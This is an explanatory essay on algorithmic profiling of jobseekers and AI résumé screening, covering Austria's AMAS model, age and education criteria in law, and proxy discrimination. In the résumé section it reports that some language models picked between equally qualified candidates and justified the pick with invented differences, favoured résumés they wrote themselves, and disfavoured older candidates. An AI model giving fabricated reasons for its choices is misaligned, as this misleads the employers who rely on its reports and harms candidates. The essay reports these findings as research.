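An agency that wants to reach more people at risk can improve its forecasts or pay for more places. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compared these options using German records on about 275,000 jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each person would be unemployed and explained 15% of the variation, which is typical of attempts to predict how people's lives will turn out.

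Suppose 1,000 people register as unemployed and 150 of them will be out of work for over a year. If the agency has time to give 100 people extra attention and uses this model to choose them, it will reach about 42 of the 150. If it has time for 250 people, it will reach about 84. It would have to see about 400 people to reach three-quarters of the 150.

The researchers compare the two ways of spending money with a ratio:

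prediction-access ratio = extra share of at-risk people reached through more places / extra share reached through better prediction

They compared adding places for another 10% of jobseekers with improving the model so that it explained another 10 percentage points of the variation. The extra places usually reached more people. If they reach twice as many additional people as the better model would, the agency should prefer them as long as they cost less than twice as much. Improving prediction tends to be the better investment when an agency has no useful forecast, or when its forecasts are nearly perfect and it already has enough places.

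A simpler model may also be good enough. The researchers tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on a sheet of paper. It reached 1–8% fewer at-risk people, which an agency could make up for by adding some places. Caseworkers could explain such a tree to jobseekers, which would help address the objection that people can't effectively contest their scores.

A later study with German data, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), found that most of the benefit of prediction came from records of a person's past contact with the employment agency. Other data added comparatively little, so collecting more might not be worth the cost.

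Both German studies assume that the aim is to reach people at risk of long-term unemployment and that unnecessary help does no harm. In the 2026 study's simulation of cash payments in Ethiopia, the best way to spend the budget depended on the planner's aim. A planner who wanted to reach as many poor households as possible should expand the programme and collect more data at the same time, while one who gave more weight to the very poorest should spend much of the initial budget on data.

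### Whether language models pick the better résumé

Researchers often test language models by comparing their choices with recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions, so a model that copies recruiters' mistakes can look accurate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) by creating pairs of résumés in which the right choice follows from the job description.

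The researchers collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to write résumés that met all of a job's required qualifications. They added one to three of the employer's preferred qualifications to make a better candidate, and removed one to three required ones to make a worse candidate. They also reworded résumés without changing the qualifications, and added names, awards or memberships that signalled race and sex. A model being tested passed if it chose the better candidate in an unequal pair and chose neither when the candidates were equally qualified.

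The table shows results for six of the nine models tested. The ranges are for résumés written by two different language models, and the last column is for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
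| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The larger, newer models were good at this task, though they still made mistakes when candidates were close. Llama 3.3 70B's results show why both tests are necessary. It was excellent at recognising equal candidates but also treated many unequal candidates as equal. For most models, over 90% of the errors on unequal pairs were of this kind, but Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse candidate in about two-thirds of its errors on these pairs.

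Declining to choose is useful if a recruiter then looks at both résumés. A system that must produce a ranked list can't decline, so details unrelated to the job may decide who comes first. Even when they could decline, some models chose between equal candidates and justified the choice with invented differences, such as better formatting. When the researchers forced a choice, the models tended to pick white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

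The test was easier than real screening. The share of correct choices in unequal pairs fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the test used real résumés posted on Reddit, and by 6 points when it covered a wider range of occupations. But all nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and accuracy generally improved in newer and larger models, so an employer using a current one can probably expect better results.

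But passing shows only that a model can compare a résumé with a job description. Finding people who will do good work also depends on the employer listing the right qualifications and candidates describing theirs honestly. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient for a valid tool.

A résumé's score can also depend on who or what wrote it. Many candidates now use language models to draft or polish their résumés, and employers may use the same models to rank them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports evidence that models tend to favour résumés they wrote over equivalent ones written by people or other models. A candidate could therefore gain an advantage by using the same model as the employer, without claiming any extra skill or experience.

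Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini weren't necessarily better at judging résumés they had written themselves. Their test measured whether a model noticed differences in qualifications, not whether it preferred its own writing, so the finding doesn't contradict the evidence of self-preference. A model could do well on the test and still give an unfair advantage to candidates who had used it to write their résumés. To check for this, an employer could have several models and a person write up the same qualifications, then compare the scores.

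## Which criteria should count: age, education and care duties

A fact about someone can improve a forecast and still be a poor reason to turn them down. Disputes about criteria are usually about five questions: whether the criterion predicts the target outcome, whether the job requires it, whether the person can change it, whether the records are accurate, and whether counting it helps or harms that person.

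A criterion can predict one outcome but not another. Age, for example, is a strong predictor of whether someone finds work but a very weak predictor of how well they do the job. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of research and reported a correlation of −0.01 between age and job performance.

A criterion can also predict well but have nothing to do with the work. An employer can explain why a van driver needs a driving licence. If drivers who play chess happened to stay longer, an employer who gave points for chess could not explain what it has to do with driving a van. A public employment service is not filling one particular job, so it should instead ask whether it needs a piece of information to choose the right help for a jobseeker.

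Unlike age, a certificate is a criterion that people can change, so it gives them a way to improve their score. However, a degree may take years, and some people will fake signals that are easier to produce.

Data accuracy varies even within one system. AMS took its data from employers' social security reports and from jobseekers themselves, and checked some of it against public registers and medical reports. Its age data was reliable. Care duties were vaguer. Achterhold and colleagues found no detailed definition in the AMAS documentation, so they counted any woman with a child as having care duties.

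The last question has no fixed answer, because the effect of a low score depends on what the organisation does with it.

### Two jobseekers and one equation

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) includes an example equation for AMAS. It calculates, at the start of a spell of unemployment, the chance that someone with a complete employment record will meet the short-term target. The calculation starts from a base group of Austrian men under 30 who have no more than compulsory schooling, work in services, live in the most favourable type of regional labour market and have no health impairment. They were in work for at least three-quarters of the past four years and had no earlier spell of unemployment.

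The base group's sum is 0.10, which the logistic formula converts to a 52% chance. The table shows some of the weights and, for each, the chance for a person who differs from the base group only in that respect.

| Difference from the base group | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
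| Apprenticeship or vocational middle school | +0.28 | 59% |
| Upper secondary school or university | +0.01 | 53% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| In work for less than three-quarters of the past four years | −0.74 | 35% |
| Unemployed at some point in one of the past four years | +0.65 | 68% |
| Unemployed at some point in three or four of them | +1.98 | 89% |
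| Least favourable type of region | −0.83 | 33% |

Suppose a man of 28 and a woman of 52 both match the base group in everything else. His sum is 0.10 and his chance is 52%. Her sum is 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 = −0.74, which gives a chance of 32%. Most of the difference comes from age, since a man of 52 would get 35%. Care duties would lower the woman's sum by another 0.15 and her chance to 29%, but they would not change a man's score.

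The weight for sex caused most of the public anger, but it is one of the smaller weights. Living in the wrong region lowered a jobseeker's score more than being over 50. The large bonus for repeated unemployment probably reflects seasonal workers whose employers rehire them every year.

A lower chance can bring more help. If both people also had an apprenticeship and one short earlier spell of unemployment, their sums would rise by 0.93. His chance would then be 74%, which would put him in the high group, where he would get little support. Hers would be 55%, too low for the high group. Unless her long-term forecast was very poor, she would go into the medium group, with more intensive counselling than he would get and access to every programme. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) makes the same point about AMAS in general, that its deductions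 would in theory have brought more support to people at a disadvantage.

The same deductions could push someone near the bottom into the low group. Nobody outside AMS can work out exactly when this would happen, because that group depends on the long-term target and the 2018 documentation includes no weights for that target. When the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the weights in the other models, AMS (2019) replied that documenting them would cost about €4,500.

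The deployed system used past success rates in small groups instead of this equation. Achterhold and colleagues describe the equation as a simplified picture of a procedure that AMS never fully disclosed.

Holl and colleagues count 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 50 × 5). The first 3 stands for men, women with care duties and women without, because men had no category for care. The other numbers count the options for age, citizenship, education, health, occupation, previous career and region.

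This method applies no general deduction for being a woman. The 52-year-old's percentage would be based on earlier women in her age group with similar records. The gap between her and a comparable man could be larger or smaller than in the equation, or it could be reversed.

### "Harsh reality"

AMS never denied that its forecasts reflected discrimination. *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), AMS's letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, defends the negative weights as expressing its observation that women and older people found work less often in most starting situations. The choice of young men as the base group made no difference to the results. If older people had been the base group, younger people would have received a bonus instead. Among the long-term unemployed, women received a bonus.

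The letter explains the rule on care duties in the same way. AMS had tested whether care duties affected later employment and found an effect for unemployed women but none for unemployed men.

In its reply to epicenter.works, AMS accepted that prejudices in the labour market would also appear in AMAS, and argued that leaving them out would distort the results. It gave the example of a 52-year-old man who loses his job after a health crisis and can no longer work in his academic profession. If the system ignored his age and illness, it would rate his chances as excellent, and he would feel that AMS wasn't taking him seriously.

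The published equation doesn't support this example very well. If he had worked steadily in services and lived in the most favourable type of region, his short-term forecast would be 53% ignoring his age and health, and 22% counting them. Both are well below the 66% needed for the high group, so counting age and health could mainly affect whether he fell into the low group.

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* challenges the claim that AMS, the Austrian public employment service, was only describing reality. The category "women" is crude, because employers in some sectors prefer to hire women. AMS also updated its figures every year, so if it withheld support from people with poor forecasts and they failed to find work as a result, the next year's forecasts for similar people would be lower.

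AMS answered that other policies would protect these groups. Johannes Kopf of the AMS board told critics that AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women, according to *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019). But the letter to the ombud, from April of that year, had already said that women's share would not necessarily stay at 50%, because the minister had changed the targets.

 

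The forecasts may well have matched what happened to people in the labour market, but that alone didn't justify using them to decide who got less help.

The lawyers whom Kayser-Bril interviewed thought accuracy was irrelevant. Catherine Barnard of Cambridge University said the procedure probably broke the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women, and that caseworkers' freedom to depart from the score "would be no defense". AMS argued that any unequal treatment was indirect and justified. That argument is hard to accept for a system that uses sex as an input.

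### Mothers and fathers

The US Supreme Court considered a similar rule on care duties in Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971). The company refused applications from women with pre-school children, but hired men with children of the same age. It pointed out that it had no bias against women in general, since women made up 75–80% of the people it hired for the job. The Court held that the law did not allow one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers.

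The Court said the company could still arguably justify its distinction between mothers and fathers if family obligations were demonstrably more relevant to job performance for women than for men. Justice Marshall objected that this exception would let employers rely on stereotypes about how mothers and fathers behave. AMS's finding about care duties was a similar claim, but it concerned finding work rather than job performance.

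Counting care duties can also do good. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) describes a toy model of an employment service in which care duties are more common among women and are the only reason women find work less often. An Austrian-style policy, which gives programme places to people with middling chances, widens the gap between women and men to 17 percentage points. A Flemish-style policy, which starts with the people at highest risk, narrows it. Both policies use the same information about care duties. Zezulka and Genin's simulation with real Swiss records found a much smaller difference between them, so the toy model does not show how large the effect would be in practice.

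### When the law allows age to count

In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 or over. An employer may use an age limit only if age is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the business reasonably needs the limit to operate normally. The Act doesn't stop employers from favoring older workers over younger ones. In General Dynamics v. Cline (2004), the Supreme Court held that workers in their forties couldn't sue their employer for treating workers over 50 better.

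Neutral rules that exclude older people are harder to challenge than neutral rules that exclude a racial group. The Supreme Court allowed such age claims in Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), but an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule don't cover age.

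EU Directive 2000/78 protects people of every age, and it covers vocational guidance and training as well as jobs. Article 6 then makes an exception that has no counterpart for race or sex. Member states may allow different treatment by age if it serves a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy or training objective, and if the means are appropriate and necessary. The article gives these examples:

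- special conditions for young people, older workers and people with caring responsibilities, to help them into work or protect them
- a minimum age, or minimum experience or seniority, for getting a job or certain benefits
- a maximum age for recruitment, based on the training the post requires or the need for a reasonable period of work before retirement

In Vital Pérez (2014), the EU Court of Justice rejected a maximum age of 30 for local police recruits in the Spanish city of Oviedo, partly because the physical tests in the selection process could already identify candidates who weren't fit enough.

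A legitimate aim doesn't justify every rule either. In Mangold (2005), the Court considered a German law that let employers put workers aged 52 or over on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason. The Court accepted the government's aim of helping older unemployed people find work. But the law applied to everyone above that age, whether or not they had been unemployed, and the Court found that it went further than the aim required.

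### An age limit written into the software

The clearest US case about age and hiring software concerned alleged age cutoffs, not predictions. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, and asked applicants for their date of birth. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the company in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

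After iTutorGroup's software rejected one applicant, she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The commission alleged that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified people because of their age. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but settled in 2023 for $365,000 and agreed to stop asking applicants for their dates of birth.

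The rule was easy to prove illegal because it was crude. Changing a single date reversed the decision, and nobody had to interpret a model's weights. The rule also set a lower age limit for women than for men.

### Graduation dates and caps on experience

Employers can exclude older candidates without using a date of birth, because other criteria can stand in for an omitted trait such as age. Someone who finished college in 1992 is probably in their fifties, and a limit of seven years' experience excludes most people of that age who have stayed in one line of work.

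Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied to the medical technology company CareFusion for a job that required at least three but no more than seven years of experience. The company hired a 29-year-old. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Kleber couldn't challenge the cap as a neutral rule that disadvantages older people, because the age discrimination law allows such challenges only from employees, not outside applicants.

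Another appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016 in a case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The company's guidelines told résumé reviewers to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. Candidates can still sue if they show that an employer meant to exclude older people. Other courts may read the law differently, and age claims by candidates are going forward against the software company Workday in California.

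A cap on experience is weak on the other tests too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of only 0.06 between experience before hiring and later performance. Employers therefore have little reason to demand long experience and no obvious reason to penalise it. Connecticut and Colorado now restrict employers from asking for graduation dates on an initial application, which removes one clue to a candidate's age but leaves the list of past jobs.

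### How language models treat older candidates

A language model that reads a résumé has the graduation date, a clue to the candidate's age, even if nobody tells it to consider age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested how this date affects the choices of ten models from different companies. They gave each model a vacancy and two candidate profiles and asked it to choose one candidate to interview. They varied the name in one profile to signal race and sex, and the graduation date in the same profile to signal an age of either 22–35 or 45–58. Each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations.

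The researchers tested every model as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and again after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Employers normally use post-trained models. All ten post-trained models chose older candidates less often, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training moved the models an average of 3.6 points further against older candidates, though two of the ten moved slightly the other way. IBM's Granite 4 showed no age gap as a base model and a 10-point gap after post-training.

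Post-training also made the models better at matching skills, job titles and degrees to the vacancy. In the one model family whose intermediate versions the researchers could examine, the age bias and the largest improvement in matching both came from the training stage in which the model learns from example answers. A developer who skipped that stage to avoid the bias would therefore lose that improvement too.

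The models also tended to reject the same people. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models had decided independently at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. In the study, 14.5% of the younger candidates and 20.1% of the older ones were excluded.

These were fairly small open models working from short structured profiles, so the figures may not apply to the larger models that many employers use. Changing only the graduation date also gives an older candidate the same list of jobs as a younger one. A model may have treated that list as short for someone who graduated so long ago, which would still disadvantage people who had taken years out to care for relatives.

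The results differ when models are asked for their opinions. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and whether they agreed with the reverse. Nine leaned towards older workers, most of them only slightly. Mistral Large disagreed with both statements, but more strongly with the one favouring the young. An employer who wants to know how a model will treat older candidates should test its choices, since a model can reject a prejudiced statement and still pick the younger person.

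### The diploma rule at Duke Power

People have some control over their schooling, which seems to make it a fairer criterion than age, but the US Supreme Court's landmark decision on hiring criteria, Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), shows the limits of that argument.

Until 1965, Duke Power let Black employees at a power station in North Carolina work only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. When the company dropped this rule, it required a high school diploma for a transfer out of the labour department. It also added two general aptitude tests for new employees who wanted a job in any other department.

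In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Segregated schools had given many Black workers a worse education, and the diploma rule then put them at a disadvantage at work too. White employees who had joined before the rule and had no diploma went on doing their jobs well and getting promoted.

The Court ruled unanimously against Duke Power. It accepted that the company may have had no bad intentions, and noted that Duke Power paid most of the cost of high school courses for employees without a diploma. But the Court held that if a requirement excludes Black candidates at a much higher rate than white ones, the employer has to show that the requirement relates to job performance. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma did. The decision established the disparate impact rule in US employment law.

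Evidence like the record of the white employees without diplomas is also useful for scoring tools. A model trained only on people with degrees can't learn whether the degree matters, but an employer that has hired some people without one can check how they did.

### What schooling predicts

Years of education have a correlation of only 0.10 with job performance in Schmidt and Hunter's review. Asking candidates to do a piece of the work, or interviewing them all with the same job-related questions, predicts performance much better.

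| Method | Correlation with job performance, Schmidt and Hunter | Revised estimate, Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The revised figures come from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022). Validity studies of this kind observe only the people employers hired, who differ less from each other than candidates do, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards. Sackett and his colleagues argue that earlier reviews often adjusted them too far.

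Even after this correction, a structured interview accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance (0.42 squared), compared with 1% for years of education. The comparison slightly understates the value of schooling, because people in the same job often have similar schooling, which leaves little variation to study, and because counting years ignores what somebody learned. A nursing qualification, for example, is obviously relevant to nursing. The evidence is strongest against general requirements, such as a degree in any subject for an office job.

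The better predictors are hard to use with thousands of candidates, because somebody has to design the tasks and questions and mark the answers. Work samples also produce a gap between Black and white candidates of about 0.67 standard deviations in the research that Sackett and his colleagues use, compared with 0.23 for structured interviews. On these figures, structured interviews are a better choice than work samples for both accuracy and equality.

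AMAS used schooling for a different purpose, to predict who would find work, and recorded it on only three levels. The example equation gave 0.28 points for an apprenticeship and 0.01 for anything from an upper secondary certificate to a doctorate. This top level averaged together people with very different prospects, so its low score does not mean that a degree is nearly worthless in the Austrian labour market.

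Allhutter describes a scenario in which this makes the system seriously underestimate a highly qualified jobseeker, whose adviser then has to deal with two contradictory assessments. According to PPC Land, AMS expected advisers to account for the missing detail themselves. An engineer could therefore get a fair assessment if the adviser noticed the problem and had time to correct it.

### Excluding older people or helping them

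Age fails most of the tests when an employer scores candidates. It barely predicts performance, few jobs require a particular age, nobody can change theirs, and counting it usually means that older people don't get the job. Employers sometimes argue that an older recruit will retire before repaying the cost of training. Article 6 allows this argument only where the post requires such training, and a general deduction for age in a scoring tool would be hard to defend on this ground.

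A public employment service has a much better reason to count age than an employer does. Older people who lose their jobs often struggle to find another, partly because employers discriminate against them, and a service that ignored this would overestimate their chances. Under a Flemish-style rule, that mistake would put them further back in the queue for help.

Under AMAS, age could count both against older jobseekers and in their favour. The age weights made older people more likely to end up in the low group, which stood to lose some expensive programmes. But AMS also planned larger wage subsidies for people with lower chances of finding work, and kept part of its budget exclusively for the over-50s and other target groups. The overall effect on a 55-year-old would have depended on her case, and AMS was still discussing how far scores should affect decisions within the protected programmes.

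A budget reserved for the over-50s is easier to understand and challenge than a weight for age inside a score, but it is less precise. It covers 55-year-olds who will soon find work and leaves out 45-year-olds who won't, which is close to the problem the EU Court found with the German law in Mangold. A forecast that counts age among other facts can direct help more accurately, as long as people with poor forecasts get more help. Eppel and colleagues' findings on who gains from programmes give little support to giving them less.

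Extra help isn't always welcome, either. The letter to the ombud discusses older people whom AMS might place in a subsidised job at a social enterprise, even though the computer predicts that it won't lead to lasting work and the adviser and perhaps the jobseeker agree. One of Austria's public ombudsmen wanted such people to be free to choose whether to take the job. AMS replied that the law didn't allow this. Jobseekers had to accept a placement that would help them return to work or risk losing benefits, and AMS had no authority to pay for one that wouldn't.

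## Whether leaving out a protected trait removes its influence

A model that leaves out sex, race and disability can still score people partly by these traits, because other criteria are correlated with them, as graduation dates are with age. The pymetrics games contain no overt information about race, yet they produced racial gaps in the data of Bommasani and colleagues.

A gap between groups doesn't by itself show that a model relies on such clues, because the groups may also differ in something that matters for the job.

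### Three explanations for the same gap

Suppose a company prefers candidates with a diploma that schools introduced fairly recently, and most of the people it rejects are over 50. The same rule and rejections could come about in different ways. A manager may have picked the diploma as a pretext for keeping older people out. A model may have found that diploma holders stay in the job longer, but they do so only because they are younger, so the diploma stands in for age. Or the diploma course may teach something the job requires, and older people are less likely to have the diploma.

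*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) reserves the term "proxy discrimination" for neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group and are useful at least partly because of that harm. This covers both a criterion used as a pretext and one that stands in for the protected trait. It does not cover a diploma requirement if the diploma predicts good work equally well among people of the same age, even if the requirement excludes many older people.

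Pretexts are the oldest form of proxy discrimination. After US laws banned banks and insurers from discriminating by race in the mid-twentieth century, many refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods instead. Whether such a practice counts as discrimination depends on the motive. In Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), a company had fired a man because his pension was about to vest. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service are distinct from age. It would have been age discrimination if the company had targeted people near a pension because it assumed they were older.

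A criterion can stand in for a protected trait without anyone intending it. A developer who wants the best prediction of how long a new hire will stay, for example, may never learn that a criterion predicts this only because it is linked to age. Prince and Schwarcz argue that disparate impact law offers weak protection against this, because the employer can defend the criterion by showing that it predicts the target.

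Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, use "proxy" more broadly, to include relevant criteria that also happen to reveal which group a person belongs to. Prince and Schwarcz object that this merges criteria that stand in for a protected trait with criteria that are merely more common in some groups than in others. The distinction is useful because an employer can remove the weight a diploma gets from standing in for a protected trait without losing information about what the diploma itself contributes. But Barocas and Selbst also have good reason to worry about criteria that are unevenly distributed, because the patterns a model discovers, they warn, may be "preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality". Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed on the disadvantage of segregated schooling even if the diploma had predicted good work.

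A tester can use statistics to distinguish a relevant criterion from a stand-in for a protected trait. The tester adds the trait to the model and checks whether the criterion still predicts as well as before. If the criterion's weight shrinks, some of that weight came from the trait. This test can't expose a pretext, because a manager with bad motives may pick a criterion that also predicts well.

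### When better data helps

A protected trait may be a proxy for another trait. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job that requires tall people and a model with no data on candidates' heights. Sex would be a useful clue to height, but the law forbids using it, so the model might rely on a clue to sex, such as which films candidates watch. Adding height to the data would solve this problem.

Sometimes nobody has a better measure than the protected trait itself. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men because they tend to drive more carefully, but insurers long had little direct data on how carefully people drove. Until sensors that record sudden braking become common, extra data about customers may mainly help a model predict their sex.

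Pregnancy is an even harder case. It often leads directly to a long absence, so an employer that predicts absences can't replace it with a more relevant fact. A model with enough data on what people buy or read could detect signs of pregnancy even if nobody intended it to.

Prince and Schwarcz call this kind of result "virtually inevitable" when a banned trait predicts the target and no permitted data measures the same thing more directly. Their claim is based on how models work, not on measurements of hiring tools, and it is most convincing for tools with a lot of data. A system with ten coarse inputs, like AMAS, has far fewer ways to reconstruct a trait that its makers leave out.

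### Amazon's résumé tool

In the best-known example from hiring, Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. According to Prince and Schwarcz, the tool tended to select men by using clues in résumés to applicants' sex.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest that men at Amazon may have been more productive because the company's culture favoured them. If so, sex did predict productivity, and the tool was correctly predicting the effects of an unfair workplace. This is a guess, as they did not study Amazon's workplace. Barocas and Selbst's work points to another possibility, that a model can learn the prejudices of the people whose past decisions it is trained on. In that case, the tool was predicting biased decisions instead of productivity. Hiding candidates' sex would not have fixed either problem.

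### A diploma that stands in for age

How much weight a stand-in borrows depends on how closely it goes together with the trait. Suppose a person's true chance of success in a job is

chance = 0.60 + 0.05 × (diploma) − 0.20 × (over 50)

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't. Of 1,000 people, 500 are over 50. Only 100 of these hold the diploma, compared with 400 of the 500 younger people.

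A model without age can only compare people who hold the diploma with people who don't. A fifth of the holders are over 50, so their average chance is 0.65 − 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.61. Four-fifths of the people without it are over 50, so their average is 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.44. The model therefore gives the diploma a weight of 0.17, although the diploma itself adds only 0.05. The other 0.12 comes from the age difference between the two groups. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

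Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to remove it. The builder first fits the model with age included, so the diploma gets its proper weight of 0.05. To score people, the builder then enters the same average age for everyone. Half the people are over 50, so everyone gets half the age deduction, or −0.10. The score is then 0.50 without the diploma and 0.55 with it. Simply deleting the age term after fitting would score everyone as if they were 50 or younger, making the scores too high on average.

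| | People | Score with age included (true chance) | Score with age left out | Score under Pope and Sydnor's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or younger, diploma | 400 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 50 or younger, no diploma | 100 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Over 50, diploma | 100 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Over 50, no diploma | 400 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Average gap between age groups | | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

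Leaving age out reduces the gap from 0.23 to 0.10, but the diploma's own effect accounts for a gap of only 0.03. Leaving age out also makes the score too low for younger people without the diploma. Their true chance is 0.60, but they score 0.44 because most people without the diploma are older.

If the diploma were the only criterion, correcting its weight would not change the ranking, since diploma holders would come first either way. The correction can change the ranking when there are other criteria. Suppose candidates also take a work test, that passing it adds 0.10 to a candidate's chance, and that half of the people in each row of the table pass. The employer selects the 500 people with the highest scores.

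| Model | Selected, 50 or younger | Selected, over 50 | Selected people who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age included | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| Age left out | 80% | 20% | 66% |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

When the model leaves out age, the diploma gets an inflated weight of 0.17 and counts for more than the test, so the employer selects everyone who holds the diploma. Correcting the weight to 0.05 makes the test count for more, and the employer selects everyone who passed it. This raises older people's selection rate from 20% to 50%, but the share of selected people who succeed falls from 66% to 62.5% because the model no longer uses the diploma as a proxy for youth.

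The method can still produce unequal selection rates. If the employer had only 250 places, it would take the people with both the diploma and a pass, who make up 40% of the younger group and 10% of the older one. The impact ratio would be 0.25, far below four-fifths, and the gap would come from a correctly weighted criterion. To close the gap, the employer would have to use one of the repairs that aim at a fairness measure, such as re-ranking.

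### The test on US profiling data

Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US system required by a 1993 law. The system ranks people who claim unemployment benefits by their risk of using up those benefits and refers people to services on that basis, according to Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007), a report for the Department of Labor.

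Pope and Sydnor conclude that their method can eliminate proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning the disputed criteria outright. That is a reasonable comparison for an organisation that would otherwise drop every criterion linked to race or age. In the diploma example, banning the diploma would close the gap completely but lose the 0.05 that it really contributes. However, a model that can use the trait, directly or through stand-ins, will usually predict better than the corrected one.

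The correction also benefits different people when the scores are used to profile jobseekers. If the scores in the example were chances of finding work, and the people with the lowest scores got help first, older jobseekers would do better under the uncorrected model. It scores them 0.10 lower than younger people on average, compared with 0.03 lower in the corrected model, so they would be nearer the front of the queue. A public employment service that wants to help people at high risk of staying unemployed may therefore have good reason to leave the proxy effect in, or to use age openly.

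Prince and Schwarcz note that later researchers cautioned against relying on the method when the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose supervisors give part-time workers unfairly low ratings, and most part-timers are women. Adding sex to the model would leave much of the penalty for part-time work in place, because men who work part-time also get low ratings.

### Using the trait in order to ignore it

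Pope and Sydnor's method needs data on the protected trait from past cases. Without the ages of the people in those cases, the builder can't tell whether the diploma is worth 0.05 or 0.17. The builder doesn't need to know a new candidate's age, however, because everyone gets the average. In this respect the method is less intrusive than setting a separate threshold for each group.

US law makes even this use of the trait risky. If an ordinary score counts race or sex, an employer can't defend it by showing that it is accurate. Starr (2023) writes in *Statistical Discrimination* that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let statistical generalisations about groups justify discrimination that is otherwise illegal. Pope and Sydnor's method differs in that two candidates who differ only in the protected trait get the same score. But the builder still used the trait to choose the weights,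 and a younger diploma holder who scores 0.55 instead of 0.61 could object to that.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expect courts to treat many fairness corrections as "algorithmic affirmative action". They see a serious risk that such corrections violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because recent cases forbid giving race a numerical weight for any purpose. That guarantee binds public bodies, so the risk is greatest for a state employment agency. For private employers, the 1991 ban on altering test results leaves open whether such corrections are legal.

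*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* challenges the view that any use of a protected trait is unconstitutional. It points out that a strict rule would have to exclude race and everything correlated with it, which includes nearly every input to an algorithm. This is a strong practical argument for using the trait to correct a model, but an employer can't rely on it to predict what a court will decide.

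Some reasons for caution are not legal. Prince and Schwarcz worry that a firm that measures how well a protected trait predicts outcomes may be tempted to use the trait deliberately, and that regulators may lack the expertise to check the calculation. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues are more permissive. They argue that, for algorithms built by private firms that may want to discriminate, the best regulation would require disclosure and otherwise leave training unrestricted. Disclosure would address part of Prince and Schwarcz's worry, provided someone competent examines what firms disclose.

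### Résumés without names or nationalities

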